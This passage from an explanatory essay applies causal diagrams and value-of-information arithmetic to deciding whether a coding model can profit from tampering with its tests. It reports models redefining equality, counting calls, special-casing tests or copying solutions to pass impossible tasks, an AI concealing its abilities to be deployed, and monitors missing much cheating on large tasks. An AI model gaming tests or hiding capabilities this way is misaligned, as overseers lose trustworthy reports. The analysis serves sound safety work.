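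Removing an arrow is sometimes easier than finding out whether it exists. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to almost zero but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only and restoring any altered files before scoring kept the models from changing the tests and avoided most of that loss.

The engineers don't need to test every arrow. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) notes that finding a whole graph is often too ambitious, and suggests choosing experiments to settle a specific feature, such as whether one variable carries another's effect to a third. The path test checks something similar about the test files. Asking an expert about the most disputed links, as Tench and Demeester do, is a sensible way to improve the whole graph, but those links may be irrelevant to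 tampering.

### When a safeguard or a test is worth the cost

As an illustration, suppose the engineers think there is a 0.10 probability that the code can alter the test files. If it can and they wrongly clear the model, the average cost is 100. A safeguard that removes the risk costs 5.

Clearing the model without a safeguard has an expected cost of $0.10 \times 100 = 10$, so the safeguard is the better choice. More generally, if the arrow exists with probability $p$, the safeguard pays when

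$$100p > 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.05.$$

A perfect test would let the engineers buy the safeguard only if they needed it, for an expected cost of $0.10 \times 5 = 0.5$. Without the test, their best option is to pay 5 for the safeguard. The test is therefore worth up to 4.5. Decision analysts call this the value of information, an idea that Everitt and colleagues credit to Ronald Howard's 1966 work.

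| Probability that the arrow exists | Expected cost of clearing the model | Cost of the safeguard | Expected cost with a perfect test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The test is most valuable at 0.05, where the engineers would otherwise be indifferent between the two options. It is less valuable at 0.50 because they are more likely to need the safeguard anyway.

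An imperfect test is worth less. At $p = 0.10$, a test that misses an existing arrow with probability $m$ but never gives a false alarm is worth $4.5 - 9.5m$. If it misses one existing arrow in five, it is worth 2.6. If it misses more than about 47% of them, it is worth nothing, because the engineers should buy the safeguard whatever the result.

The calculation changes if tampering does damage only when the model also pursues the score. Suppose the cost is 100 in that case and zero otherwise, and the engineers give it an independent probability of 0.4. Clearing the model now has an expected cost of

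$$0.10 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 4,$$

which is less than the price of the safeguard. A perfect test of the arrow would be worth 3.5, compared with 2 for a perfect test of the model's goal. The engineers should still begin with file access, even if both tests cost the same.

### Players who disagree about the diagram

So far, only the engineers have assigned probabilities to the diagrams. In the causal Bayesian games that Vonk and colleagues describe, several players agree on which diagrams are possible, but each player has their own probabilities for the diagrams and beliefs about the other players' probabilities. In one example, a defender is unsure whether an attacker knows how strongly the defender could retaliate. The defender gives two diagrams a probability of 0.5 each, while the attacker is certain of one of them.

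The engineers and the coding model could differ in the same way. The engineers might assign a probability of 0.10 to there being an arrow from the code to the test files, while a model that had already found a way to edit the files would assign it a probability of 1. The engineers would use their probability when deciding whether to buy the safeguard, but the model's own probability would affect whether it tries to tamper with the files.

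Solving such a game takes much more information than the path test. For each diagram, the analyst needs the players' utilities and the probabilities for the chance nodes, as well as the players' beliefs about the diagrams and each other. Vonk and colleagues acknowledge that the calculations may be too complex for practical use. Their definition also excludes direct paths between different players' decisions, so it would not cover a coding model that first checked whether the engineers had made the tests read-only and then decided what to do.

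A player can also be wrong about the diagram. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example in which a human tests whether an AI system is honest about its abilities, but the system believes the human is testing for dangerous capabilities. A highly capable system therefore hides its abilities. The human can see that it is lying and refuses to deploy it.

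Neither diagram alone predicts this outcome. In the human's diagram, the system does best by telling the truth, but in the system's diagram, hiding its abilities gets it deployed. Engineers may likewise need both their own diagram and the coding model's.

### Why averaging the diagrams can give the wrong answer

An analyst could combine the diagrams into one instead of keeping several. *Causal Discovery on Higher-Order Interactions* (Zanga, Scutari and Stella, 2025) describes the standard method for graphs inferred from data. An algorithm infers a graph from each of many random resamples of the data and counts how often each arrow appears. It discards arrows that appear less often than a threshold, then adds the rest to a single graph, starting with the most frequent and skipping any that would create a cycle.

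This method can lose a path that every candidate contains. Suppose the engineers know that code can reach the test files but not how, and they consider three routes equally likely:

| Candidate | Path to the score |
|---|---|
| 1 | Code → build script → test files → score |
| 2 | Code → shared folder → test files → score |
| 3 | Code → stored copy → test files → score |

All three candidate diagrams permit an incentive to tamper. But each arrow upstream of the test files appears in only one diagram, so a threshold of one half removes all six. The averaged diagram then has no path from the code to the test files, and the path test would wrongly rule out an incentive to tamper.

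Keeping the arrows' probabilities doesn't solve the problem if the analyst treats the arrows as independent. Each route would then have a probability of $1/3 \times 1/3 = 1/9$, and the probability of at least one route would be

$$1 - (8/9)^3 \approx 0.30,$$

although the engineers are certain that a route exists. Zanga and colleagues note that arrows on the same causal path tend to be correlated. They propose counting each variable together with its direct causes, which in their simulations worked better than counting single arrows, especially when data were scarce.

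An average can also contain a path that no candidate has. Suppose a path needs three arrows, and each of three candidates lacks a different one. Every arrow then appears in two of the three candidates, so the averaged diagram includes the whole path.

Combining all the arrows avoids the first mistake but not the second. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes an argument for doing this when people agree on the order of the variables and want to keep only the independences that everyone accepts. As before, combining the arrows is cautious for the control test but not for response incentives.

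A better approach is to look for the path in each diagram and then add up the probabilities of the diagrams that contain it. In the example with three routes, this gives the right answer of 1. Viinikka, Pensar and colleagues do this for larger problems in *Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs* (2020). They sample graphs according to their probability given the data and use the samples to estimate the probability that one variable affects another. *Causal Preference Elicitation* likewise measures the accuracy of each sampled graph before averaging the results.

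For the control test, the analyst should count only the graphs in which both the decision affects the variable and the variable affects the utility. The resulting probability depends on the assumptions behind the sampling, and Viinikka and colleagues assume faithfulness and no hidden variables. A competent agent that cancels out its own effects would violate faithfulness, so it could still mislead the analyst.

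### When the true diagram is not among the candidates

All the candidate diagrams may be wrong. Assigning them probabilities that add up to 1 does not address this, because it leaves no probability for a diagram that isn't listed. Foxabbott and colleagues assume that the correct diagram is in the set.

The four diagrams of the coding model have this problem. If the grader always restores the original test files, only the two diagrams without the arrow remain, and both show no incentive to tamper with the files. But when Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, models still found other ways to pass impossible tasks:

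- They changed what "equal" meant, so that any answer matched the expected one.
- They counted how often a function had run, so that it could give different answers to the same input.
- They wrote code that recognised a particular test and gave the answer it expected.

The first method interferes with the grading process, so it is tampering. In the five-node diagram, it uses the same arrow from code to score as honest work, so the engineers would need another node for how the grader compares answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes downloading and copying a published solution, which is another way to get a high score without doing the task.

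Impossible tasks can reveal that a set of diagrams is incomplete. If engineers block every shortcut in the diagrams and a model still passes an impossible task, it must have used a shortcut they left out. If it never passes, that is weaker evidence that the diagrams are complete, because the model may not have tried a shortcut.

The engineers can also ask people to get a perfect score by any means, or have another language model read the coding model's work. Zhong and colleagues' automated monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short programming problems, but only 42–65% on larger software tasks. The engineers would therefore find some of the missing routes but could easily overlook others.

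Setting aside some probability for unlisted routes can help in deciding on safeguards. With the illustrative costs above, a 6% chance of an unlisted route would justify a safeguard that costs 5, but only if it blocked unlisted routes too. Restoring the test files would not block them. Having a programmer review every high-scoring solution might, though it could cost more.

The written conclusion should specify what the engineers checked. For example, they could report that they found no incentive to alter the test files in any diagram with these five variables, as long as the grader restores the originals before scoring. If the company later lets the model write its own tests, the engineers will have to redraw the diagrams.
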